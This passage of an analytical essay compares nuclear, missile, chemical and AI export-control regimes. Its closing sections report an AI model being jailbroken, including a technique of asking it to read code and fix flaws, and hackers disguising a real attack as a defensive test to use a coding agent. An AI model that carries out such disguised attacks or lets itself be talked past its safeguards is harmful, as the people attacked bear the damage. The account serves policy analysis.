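Here n is the number of suppliers and r is the number the buyer makes compete at one time. Ten suppliers taken four at a time give 210, which is the number of different groups of four the buyer could invite. Gheorghe describes this as 210 possible bids, but if each supplier makes one offer, the buyer has only ten. If all ten competed at once, the formula would give 1, even though that would be the toughest contest the buyer could hold. The formula also doesn't measure how far any supplier will relax its terms, which matters most for proliferation.

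A buyer that wants a bomb needs only one lax supplier. Suppose, for illustration, that each supplier independently has a 10 percent chance of agreeing to sell a reprocessing plant without safeguards. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent, with three suppliers, and 65 percent with ten. This calculation supports Gheorghe's point about numbers better than the figure of 210 does. But if all ten adopt the same rule and keep to it, the buyer gains very little from having ten to choose from.

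In Gheorghe's model, the cartel has two main rules. Members don't sell enrichment or reprocessing plants, except in special circumstances, and they sell reactors only under safeguards. Ideally these are "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of the buyer's nuclear facilities, as in American agreements since 1978. Suppliers can still compete to sell reactors, which are not enough on their own to make a bomb. Gheorghe thinks sanctions and military strikes are poor substitutes for a cartel, since a determined buyer can replace a destroyed plant if someone will sell it another.

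### Why rivalry weakens a cartel

Suppliers are constantly tempted to cheat, so a cartel needs members strong enough to punish those that do. Great powers have the money and influence to do this, but rival great powers have reasons to undermine each other. Each may fear that its restraint will hand a valuable customer to the other.

The number of great powers also matters. When there are several, they find it harder to agree on rules and punishments, and each is tempted to leave the work to the others. When there are two, each can at least discipline the suppliers in its own bloc. A single great power has no equal to negotiate with and can pressure everyone. Gheorghe derives five predictions from this.

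| Great powers | Rivalry between them | Control of the market | Spread of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several | Intense | Very weak | Sharp rise |
| Two | Intense | Weak | Steep growth |
| Several | Mild | Limited | Moderate rise |
| Two | Mild | Strong | Slows down |
| One | None | Very strong | Levels off |

Only three of the five arrangements can be tested against history. Gheorghe treats 1945–74 as a period of two powers in intense rivalry, 1975–90 as two powers in mild rivalry, and 1991–2014 as American dominance. She thinks the world has since been moving towards several great powers, which would be the most dangerous arrangement if their rivalry is intense. With only ten nuclear-armed states on record, it would also be hard to tell a "sharp rise" from "steep growth".

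### How India played its suppliers

India was the most skilful buyer of the early period. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran its Atomic Energy Commission from 1948, made sure each supplier knew about the others. After France offered a research reactor in 1951, Indian officials said two other governments would probably cooperate on the project, but didn't name them. A British official worried that Britain was "running a bad third to the French and the Americans". In 1955 Britain supplied designs for a better reactor than the French one, on terms that gave India more control.

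Bhabha used the Cold War in the same way. He accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, while the United States was arranging to supply a reactor near Bombay, and the Indians would neither confirm nor deny that they had a Soviet deal. Later they volunteered details of what the Soviets could provide. American officials wanted the Indian market partly for its own sake and partly because they thought that, as India's supplier, they could better prevent a weapons programme.

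Canada and the United States completed a deal for India's CIRUS research reactor in 1956. An American company, Vitro International, helped design India's first reprocessing plant, apparently without needing an export licence. India refused to put its imported facilities under international safeguards and preferred separate arrangements with each supplier. It began producing plutonium in 1964, the year China tested a bomb, and in May 1974 it set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from CIRUS.

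Competition was only one reason for the loose terms. In *Finally a functional regime*, a history based on British archives, Stewart (2025) points out that CIRUS had no safeguards partly because the governments agreed on the sale before the IAEA existed.

A market with only one supplier can be dangerous too. Choi (2012), in *Nuclear Supply Dynamics*, compared India with North Korea and South Korea in the 1960s and 1970s. Canada and the United States both compromised on safeguards to win Indian business. But the Soviet Union, which was almost the only supplier to North Korea, gave little attention to the risk there, and other suppliers ignored such a small market. Terms were strictest in South Korea, where competition was moderate and the United States persuaded Canada to adopt the same conditions. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and South Korea also depended on American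 troops. Still, the North Korean case is a good reason to doubt that fewer suppliers always means stricter terms.

### The founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group

India's nuclear test alarmed the governments that had helped the country. In July 1974, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger discussed with his staff how to bring the main suppliers together. According to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), he wanted to act with other powers and did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote".

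A committee of exporters already existed under the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, but France had not joined the treaty and would not accept rules based on it. The United States therefore started a separate group, at first in secret, with Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany. This became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

The members agreed fairly quickly on their first guidelines. Buyers had to protect their material against theft, accept safeguards on their purchases and promise not to make nuclear explosives. They also needed consent to resell those purchases or to enrich uranium above 20 percent in an imported plant. Suppliers promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology but did not ban such sales.

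The hardest question was whether safeguards should also cover all the buyer's other nuclear facilities. Canada strongly supported this. France refused, and an American report on the 1975 meeting, *September 16-17 Nuclear Suppliers' Meeting* (Vest), records that the French thought it amounted to imposing the Non-Proliferation Treaty on non-members. Stewart found that Britain expected four of the seven governments to support full-scope safeguards and two more to follow if France agreed. The group worked by consensus, so France could block the change alone. Britain suggested a compromise in which safeguards would extend to any plant that handled safeguarded material, but American officials doubted that France would like it any better.

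The British records make it hard to accept Gheorghe's description of the NSG of these years as highly effective. After September 1977 the full group did not meet again until March 1991. France opposed further meetings, partly because developing countries would think the suppliers were ganging up on them. The Carter administration had become more interested in a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle.

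The group had also failed to deal with ordinary industrial goods that a weapons programme could use. As early as 1976, Britain learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, electrical devices that run lifts and factory machinery but can also drive enrichment centrifuges. Because the group held no meetings where they could raise the problem, British officials approached other manufacturing countries one at a time. They were wary of asking Moscow because they feared the Soviet Union would use the matter to draw Pakistan closer. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

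This episode supports Gheorghe's claim that rivalry hinders control. But it took place in years that she classes as having mild rivalry and strong control.

### The rules since 1992

The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 led the Nuclear Suppliers Group to meet again, because Iraq had relied largely on dual-use goods that the group's guidelines didn't cover. France joined the non-proliferation treaty in 1992, which removed its old objection to full-scope safeguards. That year the members made these safeguards a condition of new nuclear sales to countries without nuclear weapons, and adopted a list of 67 categories of dual-use goods.

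NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* explains how the dual-use rules limit competition. A member that refuses an export notifies the others, and they must consult it before approving a similar sale. This makes it difficult for a buyer to go from one supplier to the next until one agrees.

The group is not based on a treaty and has no formal way to punish a member. Each government applies the guidelines through its own export laws. The group has still grown from seven governments to 48. The United States brought in Argentina, Brazil, China and South Africa, but not India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. Gheorghe argues that most buyers became afraid to deal with suppliers outside the group, because doing so would immediately bring them under suspicion. Iran and North Korea were serious exceptions, and both obtained enrichment technology from Pakistan.

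Members continued to disagree about their own sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. Gheorghe writes that they agreed to ban such sales in the early 1990s, but Stewart found that they did not go beyond their earlier promise of restraint. In 2011 they adopted more precise criteria. A buyer should belong to the non-proliferation treaty and have the IAEA's Additional Protocol in force or, until then, an approved regional arrangement. Saudi Arabia's 2026 agreement with the United States does not require the Additional Protocol, so an American sale of enrichment technology to the Saudis would be hard to reconcile with these criteria.

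### The exception for India

On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards. The group had been formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and India had never joined the non-proliferation treaty. The United States wanted India as a partner and a customer, and it pressed reluctant members to agree.

The Nonpro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) summarises the commitments India made in return. India separated its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and put the civilian ones under safeguards. It also promised to sign an Additional Protocol, not to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology, and to bring its export controls into line with the group's. Suppliers could then sell to India's safeguarded civilian facilities.

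The best argument for the exemption was that it brought India, a potential outside supplier, much closer to the cartel's rules. But India kept its weapons and its military plants, and imported fuel for power stations let it save more of its own uranium for bombs. Other governments could also see that a country might defy the rules for decades and then get an exception by becoming important enough.

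India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016 and still doesn't have it. China has led the opposition, and in 2019 it said that India must sign the non-proliferation treaty first. Most of the large suppliers support India, but as CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence institute, explains, the group decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough. China can therefore keep India out, just as France was able to block full-scope safeguards in the 1970s.

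### Romania before and after the cartel

Romania tried to buy nuclear technology before and after the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) was formed. In 1967, its prime minister told Soviet leaders that Romania had no plans to build nuclear weapons because it couldn't, but that it probably would if it could. The Soviet Union offered a power reactor that year on condition that Romania use Soviet fuel and return it after use, but Romania preferred to look for other suppliers.

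Romania played Britain off against France for a small research reactor, then negotiated over power reactors with Canada, Italy, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. Canada's terms were so generous that the head of its state reactor company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" Canada won the contract for five heavy water reactors, which produce more plutonium than light water reactors do. In 1974 an American company sold Romania a research reactor after competing with the French.

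Romania also wanted hot cells, shielded chambers in which technicians can separate plutonium from spent fuel. It negotiated with the United States until the Carter administration took a harder line. In 1978 it bought them from a French company at a lower price and with lighter inspections. Romanian scientists used them to extract a small amount of plutonium in 1985. Romania gave up its effort to become a hedger after the 1989 revolution overthrew its dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu.

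Gheorghe interprets this as a cartel tightening its controls. The bargaining before 1975 fits her theory very well, but the later years fit less well because a member of the cartel sold the hot cells three years after the cartel's founding. The change of government also explains more simply why Romania stopped. Her strongest evidence is that Romania bought no more nuclear technology from the West after 1978, when its leaders feared inspection of all their facilities, and that it could not have built a full reprocessing plant without foreign help.

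### What the numbers show

Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors, and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Transfers of enrichment and reprocessing plants, the most dangerous part of the market, were largely unrestricted before 1975 and then fell steeply. The few later transfers came with strict safeguards.

The number of new nuclear-armed states also fell. Seven countries acquired the bomb in 1945–74, two in 1975–90 and one, North Korea, in 1991–2014. That is about one every four years, then one every eight, then one in 24. The total number of nuclear-armed states did not change in the last period, because South Africa gave up its weapons.

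This comparison is weaker than it looks. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the bomb by 1952, before there was much of a nuclear market. Excluding them, four countries acquired it in the 22 years to 1974 and two in the next 16. Gheorghe counts India from its 1974 test, but some scholars date its first usable weapons to the late 1980s. Moving India to the later period gives three countries in 22 years and then three in 16, so the pace would have risen after the NSG's founding.

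The slowdown after 1991 doesn't depend on these choices, and it fits Stewart's finding that the group became fully functional only in the early 1990s. But the end of the Cold War changed many governments' reasons for wanting a bomb, and one new nuclear state instead of three or four is weak evidence for a theory.

In *Market of Doom*, the book that followed the article, Gheorghe names Iraq and Brazil as latecomers that faced united suppliers. Iraq is a doubtful example, since it bought a great deal from companies in the supplier countries before a war ended its programme.

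### Other explanations for the slowdown

Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, finds Gheorghe's argument persuasive but suggests two simpler explanations. The first is that treaties and norms against nuclear weapons grew stronger over time, whatever the balance of power. The non-proliferation treaty came first, followed by regional nuclear-free zones, a test ban treaty and a 2004 Security Council resolution that required every country to have export controls. The second is that suppliers sold freely in the 1950s because they underestimated the danger, and learned from India's test not to do so again.

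In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) attribute the slowdown in nuclear proliferation to a bargain between the superpowers. Using a game-theoretic model, they argue that most countries were willing to go without nuclear weapons as long as others did too. The United States and the Soviet Union then had to coerce only the few that weren't, which made enforcement feasible. The superpowers colluded because both had seen how much trouble an ally could cause once it had its own nuclear weapons, as France had in NATO and China had with the Soviet Union.

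The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes that motive in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017). He thinks the superpowers cooperated mainly because each could now destroy the other and both wanted stability in Europe. The Soviet Union's greatest worry there was a German bomb.

The historical record does not yet show which of these accounts is right, because the possible causes occurred together. India's test came during a thaw between the superpowers and a few years after the non-proliferation treaty took effect. The discovery of Iraq's programme coincided with the Soviet collapse. The return of great-power rivalry should make the explanations easier to tell apart.

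| Explanation | What should happen to enrichment and reprocessing sales as rivalry grows |
|---|---|
| A cartel that depends on great-power relations | They rise, even if the treaties remain in force |
| Stronger treaties and norms | They stay low while the treaties hold |
| Lessons from India's test | They stay low while suppliers remember the danger |
| Superpower collusion | They stay low if the rivals still fear new nuclear states more than they value the customers |

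Early proposes much the same test. A sharp increase in these sales over the next ten to twenty years would show that Gheorghe was right. Records of refused sales would also help, since they might show whether a government refused because of American pressure, a treaty obligation or its own fear of another India.

The early evidence is mixed. Gheorghe warned in 2019 that Saudi Arabia could turn to China if American terms were strict, and that Washington would then hesitate to demand a ban on enrichment. The 2026 agreement came about much as Gheorghe had predicted. American support for enrichment in South Korea is also consistent with a general loosening of export rules, although it owes less to fear of Chinese competition. But neither country has yet received an enrichment plant. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026) reports that the NSG finished a five-year review of enrichment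 technology in 2024 and left its special arrangements for enrichment exports unchanged. Russia, China and the United States were still able to agree to keep an old rule, even if they could not agree on a new member.

### Missiles, and the drones below the limit

In 1987 the United States and six allies set up a similar agreement for missiles, the Missile Technology Control Regime. It now has 35 members. Their strictest rule covers missiles, space rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. Members have agreed to refuse nearly all exports of these systems, and never to export a factory to make them. They decide on smaller systems case by case.

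China is not a member. It promised in the 1990s to follow the guidelines and applied to join in 2004, but the members turned it down because they doubted its export controls. North Korea never made such a promise, and sold ballistic missiles to Iran, Pakistan and Syria.

The American Reaper drone is well above the limit, and until the mid-2010s the United States had sold armed drones only to Britain. Jordan and the United Arab Emirates asked for American ones, failed to get them and bought Chinese ones instead. Iraq, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Nigeria also bought from China.

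China is outside the agreement, but its membership might have done little to change this. Its CH-4 carries about 345 kilograms and its Wing Loong II about 480, so both fall below the strictest limit. Turkey, a member since 1997, has sold its Bayraktar TB2, which carries about 150 kilograms, to more than thirty countries. The drafters of the missile rules were trying to stop the delivery of nuclear warheads and did not have in mind drones that destroy tanks with 22-kilogram bombs.

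Canada tried to use its own leverage over Turkey. In October 2020 it suspended exports of the camera system that the TB2 drone used to find targets, after evidence emerged that Azerbaijan was using the drones against Armenian forces. But Turkey was able to replace Canada as a supplier, and switched to a camera made by the Turkish company Aselsan.

The United States responded to the competition by loosening its own terms. In 2020 it announced that it would treat large drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in the less restricted category, a change that covered the Reaper. In 2025 it began to review large drones more like crewed aircraft than missiles. There is a reasonable case for this, because an American seller can attach conditions only if it wins the order. But this is the process Gheorghe describes, and other members can now reinterpret the limits for their own products.

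### Paying Russia to join

Suppliers can also be paid to join a cartel. In 1991 the Soviet space company Glavkosmos agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. These engines are much better suited to satellite launchers than to weapons, because the fuel is hard to store. But the missile agreement also covers space rockets, and in 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on both Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency.

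Sanctions alone did not settle the matter. Russia was short of money and had excellent rockets, but most commercial satellites were American or contained American parts, so they needed an American licence to travel to a Russian launch site. In September 1993 the United States offered to let Russia launch up to eight commercial satellites into high orbit by the end of 2000, at prices close to Western ones, and join the space station project. In return, Russia agreed to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime. It had already withdrawn the manufacturing technology from its rocket engine deal with India, though it still supplied finished engines. Russia became a full member of the regime in 1995.

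The offer worked because the United States controlled something that Russia wanted and could not easily get elsewhere. The launch quota kept the commercial cost low by protecting Western rocket companies from Russian prices. The larger gain was that Russia, a major supplier, accepted the rules. The effect on India's missiles was probably small, because India's long-range weapons use solid fuel. India later developed its own hydrogen engine, which first flew successfully in 2014, more than twenty years after the original contract.

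### Making outsiders pay

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, puts pressure on countries to join by restricting trade with non-members. Members may transfer the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, only to other members. Since April 2000, with minor exceptions, they also may not trade a second group of chemicals with non-members. This group includes thiodiglycol, which can be used to make inks or mustard gas. Members may export a third group, which has large industrial uses, to non-members only with an end-use certificate.

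A ban like this grows stronger as more countries join, because outsiders lose more of their suppliers and customers. This pressure influenced even the United States, where chemical companies warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect. The companies' support probably did not decide the vote by itself, but it helped counter the argument that the treaty was bad for business.

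By the mid-2020s, 193 states had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Egypt and North Korea had not signed, and Israel had signed but not ratified. Syria stayed out for sixteen years despite the trade restrictions. It joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening to bomb it after a sarin attack near Damascus, but later used chemical weapons again. Losing access to some industrial chemicals matters to a country with a chemical industry and little interest in the weapons, but much less to a government that thinks its survival depends on them.

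### Trade and AI certification

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar arrangement for AI. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's laws and regulators met minimum safety standards. It would certify countries, not companies, so national regulators would still deal with the companies and could protect the companies' secrets.

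One possible standard would require a country to license any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, a threshold that would need to change as methods improved. The developer would have to describe the training and hardware in advance, and either the developer or an outside body would assess the risks.

Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to those countries. Trager and colleagues take the idea partly from aviation, where the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's regulators fall below international standards. They also borrow the rule that one supplier should not make a sale that another has refused.

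The proposal cleverly requires countries to put these trade restrictions into their own law in order to be certified. Normally each government hopes that others will bear the cost of punishing a cheat, so nobody does. Under this scheme, punishment would be automatic unless governments acted to stop it. Trager and colleagues admit that this would make the agreement harder to start. They also warn that if one of a few key markets left, others might follow, and the scheme could weaken or collapse.

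Research has found that treaties linked to trade are more likely to achieve their aims, but this may be partly because governments are more willing to attach trade penalties to rules they already expect to keep. The import ban would also be very hard to apply, because customs laboratories that can identify a chemical such as thiodiglycol cannot determine which AI model helped to design a product such as a washing machine.

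Aviation is also an easier case because no government gains much from having unsafe airlines, so even a modest loss of access is enough to make it comply. A government that expects a military or economic advantage from less restricted AI would give up far more by joining. If it also had a large home market and made its own chips, as China increasingly does, exclusion would harm it less.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries could start the scheme and admit others later. A group without China would leave out the most important outside supplier. If the group included both China and the United States, the two rivals would have to accept the same judgment about which countries had failed, even when it concerned one of them.

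## Selling the use of a technology without the means to make it

A cartel decides which goods its members sell, and each supplier decides how much of the technology to hand over with them. Under black-box supply, the supplier keeps the design and often the ability to switch the product off. A buyer can use the product for decades without getting much closer to making one.

Black-box supply protects against copying better than against misuse. A sealed centrifuge does little to help the buyer build more, but it can still enrich uranium for a bomb. When the output itself is dangerous, as pictures of an army's positions can be, the supplier has to control each order as well as the design.

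| Product | What the buyer gets | What the seller keeps | How fast the seller can stop it | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed centrifuges | Machines that enrich uranium | Design and manufacture | Slowly | Operating experience, and the machines themselves if the host seizes them |
| Reactor fuel with take-back | Heat for electricity | Fuel-making and, later, the plutonium | Within a year or two | Training, and spent fuel while it cools |
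| Satellite images | Pictures | The satellite | At once, for new pictures | Every picture already sold |
| Online AI model | Answers | The model's parameters and training methods | At once | Answers, which can do harm or help to train another model |
| Open-weight AI model | The parameters | Training data and methods | Never | Everything needed to run and alter the model |

### Centrifuges that the operator may not copy

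Urenco's centrifuges come from the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco owns jointly with the French nuclear industry. ETC equipped a Urenco plant in New Mexico, which opened in 2010, and a French plant at Tricastin, which opened in 2011. The British, Dutch and German governments allowed this under treaties with the United States in 1992 and France in 2005, on condition that the technology stayed secret. ETC's own staff assemble and install the machines. The operators control the flow of uranium through the plant but don't learn how to make a rotor that can withstand the speed at which a centrifuge spins.

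France had good reason to accept. It had spent years developing laser enrichment before giving it up in 2003. Its old diffusion plant needed the electricity from as many as three nearby reactors, and the centrifuges that replaced it use about a fiftieth as much. Buying the use of centrifuges ended France's search for a better technology, as the theory of market control predicts.

France and the United States were low-risk customers, however, because both already had nuclear weapons. In a country without them, black-box terms would make it harder to build a second plant but would not stop the government from misusing the first. It could expel the foreign staff and rearrange the pipes to enrich the uranium further. Hartigan and colleagues point out that a country can acquire sensitive technology under safeguards and then leave the non-proliferation treaty without violating it. Withholding spare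 parts would work slowly, since good centrifuges can spin for decades with almost no maintenance. The supplier could install a remote switch, but a government that wants enrichment to be independent would probably refuse it.

Secrecy also weakens with time. Russia sold China centrifuge plants in the 1990s without the technology to make the machines, and by 2013 China was running its own centrifuges. It is not public how much Chinese engineers learned from the Russian machines. Hiding a design from customers does not stop insiders from leaking it. In Urenco's worst leak, A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s.

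### Russian fuel at Bushehr

In 1995 Russia agreed to finish a power reactor at Bushehr in Iran, which German engineers had abandoned after the 1979 revolution. The United States objected for years. In February 2005 Russia and Iran agreed that Russia would supply the reactor's fuel and take it back after use, so that Iran would not need an enrichment plant to run the reactor or a reprocessing plant to deal with the waste.

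Returning the spent fuel matters because of how much plutonium it contains. A reactor of this size discharges roughly 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which about 1 percent, or 200 kilograms, is plutonium. The IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb, so each year's fuel contains enough for about 25. The fuel is too hot and radioactive to ship at first. If it cools for five years before shipment, the country always has about a tonne of plutonium on its territory, enough for 125 bombs if the fuel is reprocessed. Take-back therefore limits the stock without eliminating it, and inspectors still have to monitor the cooling pond.

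Take-back also helps the buyer, which makes it more attractive to buyers than most non-proliferation conditions. A customer that can send its spent fuel abroad doesn't have to dispose of it, a problem that most governments have failed to solve. When Hartigan and colleagues wrote in 2015, no country had opened a permanent store for nuclear waste, and there was no working international market for disposal.

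Russia had less success using the fuel as leverage. In March 2007 American and European officials said Moscow had told Iran that it would withhold the fuel until Iran suspended enrichment. Russia denied this and blamed the delay on late payments. It delivered the first fuel that December, when Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges installed at its Natanz plant. President George W. Bush supported the delivery and argued that Iran no longer needed to learn to enrich. Iran kept adding centrifuges. The Bushehr arrangement dealt with the plutonium from one reactor, but Iran's route to a bomb was uranium enrichment, using technology it had obtained elsewhere.

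### Pictures from American satellites

American companies need a federal licence to run satellites that photograph the earth. In 1994 the Clinton administration allowed them to sell pictures sharp enough to be useful to an army, partly because it expected foreign companies to sell such pictures anyway. The licences let the government restrict what a company photographed or sold when national security or foreign policy required it, a power known as shutter control.

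Ikonos, a satellite that the American company Space Imaging launched in 1999, could show objects about a metre across. When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, pictures this sharp could have revealed where its forces were. The government had the legal power to stop their sale, but the National Imagery and Mapping Agency instead paid about $1.9 million for a month's exclusive rights to Ikonos pictures of the area. It renewed the deal, then let it lapse in December.

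Critics called this "checkbook shutter control", but it had advantages over an order. News organisations had threatened to fight any formal ban in court as a restraint on the press, and a purchase gave them much less to sue over. The purchase also compensated the company, so it had no reason to regret taking an American licence. But one payment was enough only because no other company was selling pictures as sharp.

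The US government once barred American companies from selling satellite pictures sharper than 50 centimetres, the width of ground covered by each dot in the image. By 2012 Airbus was selling pictures at that level, and in 2014 Washington lowered the American limit to 25 centimetres. In 2020 the Commerce Department began to base its restrictions on what competitors sell. A company whose pictures are much the same as those from foreign sellers now faces only light conditions. If nobody else sells anything similar, the department can add temporary limits, normally for one year and for three at most.

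A 1996 law barred American companies from selling satellite pictures of Israel that were more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. For more than twenty years the government interpreted this as a limit of two metres. It changed the limit to 40 centimetres in 2020, well after foreign companies had begun to sell much sharper pictures than the old limit allowed.

Tying the rules to foreign competition makes sense because an American limit on a picture protects nobody if anyone can buy the same picture in France. But it also lets foreign companies decide when each American restriction ends, by selling comparable pictures.

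The seller's power to cut off a customer has lasted better. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government service. The United States was pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia at the time, and did not accuse it of misusing the images. It restored access within days. European companies could supply some of the missing images, though probably not all of them at once.

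### AI models as an online service

A company that sells access to an AI model online keeps the parameters, the billions of numbers that training produces, on its own servers or those of a trusted cloud company. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers. This is a stricter form of black-box supply than selling a sealed centrifuge, because the customer never has the machine. The seller can also inspect every request, whereas a centrifuge's maker can't inspect each use once the machine has left the plant.

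Companies that sell access to AI models can limit who uses them and how. They write usage rules and train the models to refuse requests that break them. They can ask for identification before opening certain accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused companies elsewhere that are majority Chinese-owned. A seller can also release its most dangerous model in stages, starting with a few customers it trusts.

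Anthropic combined most of these controls in June 2026, when it released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, went only to a small group of partners that defend computer systems. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block harmful requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless too, so that a trick that got past them would be more likely to expose something harmless than something dangerous. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

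These safeguards have limits. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round its safeguards. A customer can also lie about the purpose of a request. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations in 2025. The hackers passed the attack off as a test of defences, and the model carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic's regional limits had evidently failed to keep the group out. But because the hackers were using Anthropic's servers, the company was able to detect the campaign, which had succeeded against only a few targets.

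### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

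The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic complied with the directive, but argued that recalling models on this standard would essentially stop all new releases by every leading company.

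Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. One was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could withdraw. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. If the result is right, the order kept very little from a determined attacker while it was in force, and took a much more useful product away from everyone else.

The order also relied on a broad reading of the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, traces it to the department's powers over emerging technologies essential to national security and over exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The order, however, applied to foreigners from every country. The department had also said in published opinions from 2009,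 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the department's authority to remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. Commerce Department researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were very strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nineteen days after its withdrawal.

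Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly and to devote staff and computing power to joint research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would measure how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion.

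Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. The US government had used an export control, a power it normally uses against foreign buyers, to change the conduct of an American seller. Ten days before the order, it had asked AI companies to offer voluntarily much of what it got.

### What buyers learned about dependence

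The direct harm to foreign customers was probably modest, because they had been using Fable 5 for only three days and most could go back to an older model. The larger effect was on their expectations. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best models is now a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from allies. They expect losing access to become more dangerous as these models become more important for defending power grids, banks and government networks.

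European governments reacted quickly. The European Commission said the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Austria urged the EU to look into hosting Anthropic in Europe (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026). When a senior EU official went to Washington to join an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, his main request was for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he did not get one.

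Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks the Europeans misread the episode. He argues that the US government panicked over a reported jailbreak and used the only tool it had, and that a government trying to coerce its allies could do so without shutting off some of its own most profitable products. This is a fair account of American motives, but customers also have to plan for what a supplier can do. Reiners still thinks Washington should guarantee access, because refusing to do so encourages Europe to look for alternatives.

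No foreign customer had broken a promise in June, so the order didn't give them a reason to behave better, but it did give them some reason to depend less on the United States. When France and the Netherlands had doubts about American enrichment, they took years to build their own plants, whereas a company worried about its AI supply can download a replacement the same day.

Training a replacement model is much harder. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year, and that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind them. They advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees, pool resources with their neighbours and run open-weight models on computers within their own borders.

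### How open-weight models undercut the arrangement

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, it gives up nearly every control that the online seller relies on. It can't watch what users do, close their accounts or withdraw the model. Before release, it can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but someone with the parameters can often undo that training fairly easily.

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how far open-weight AI models lag behind closed ones, which developers sell access to online while keeping the parameters private. On the hacking tests in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI describes the gap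 as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

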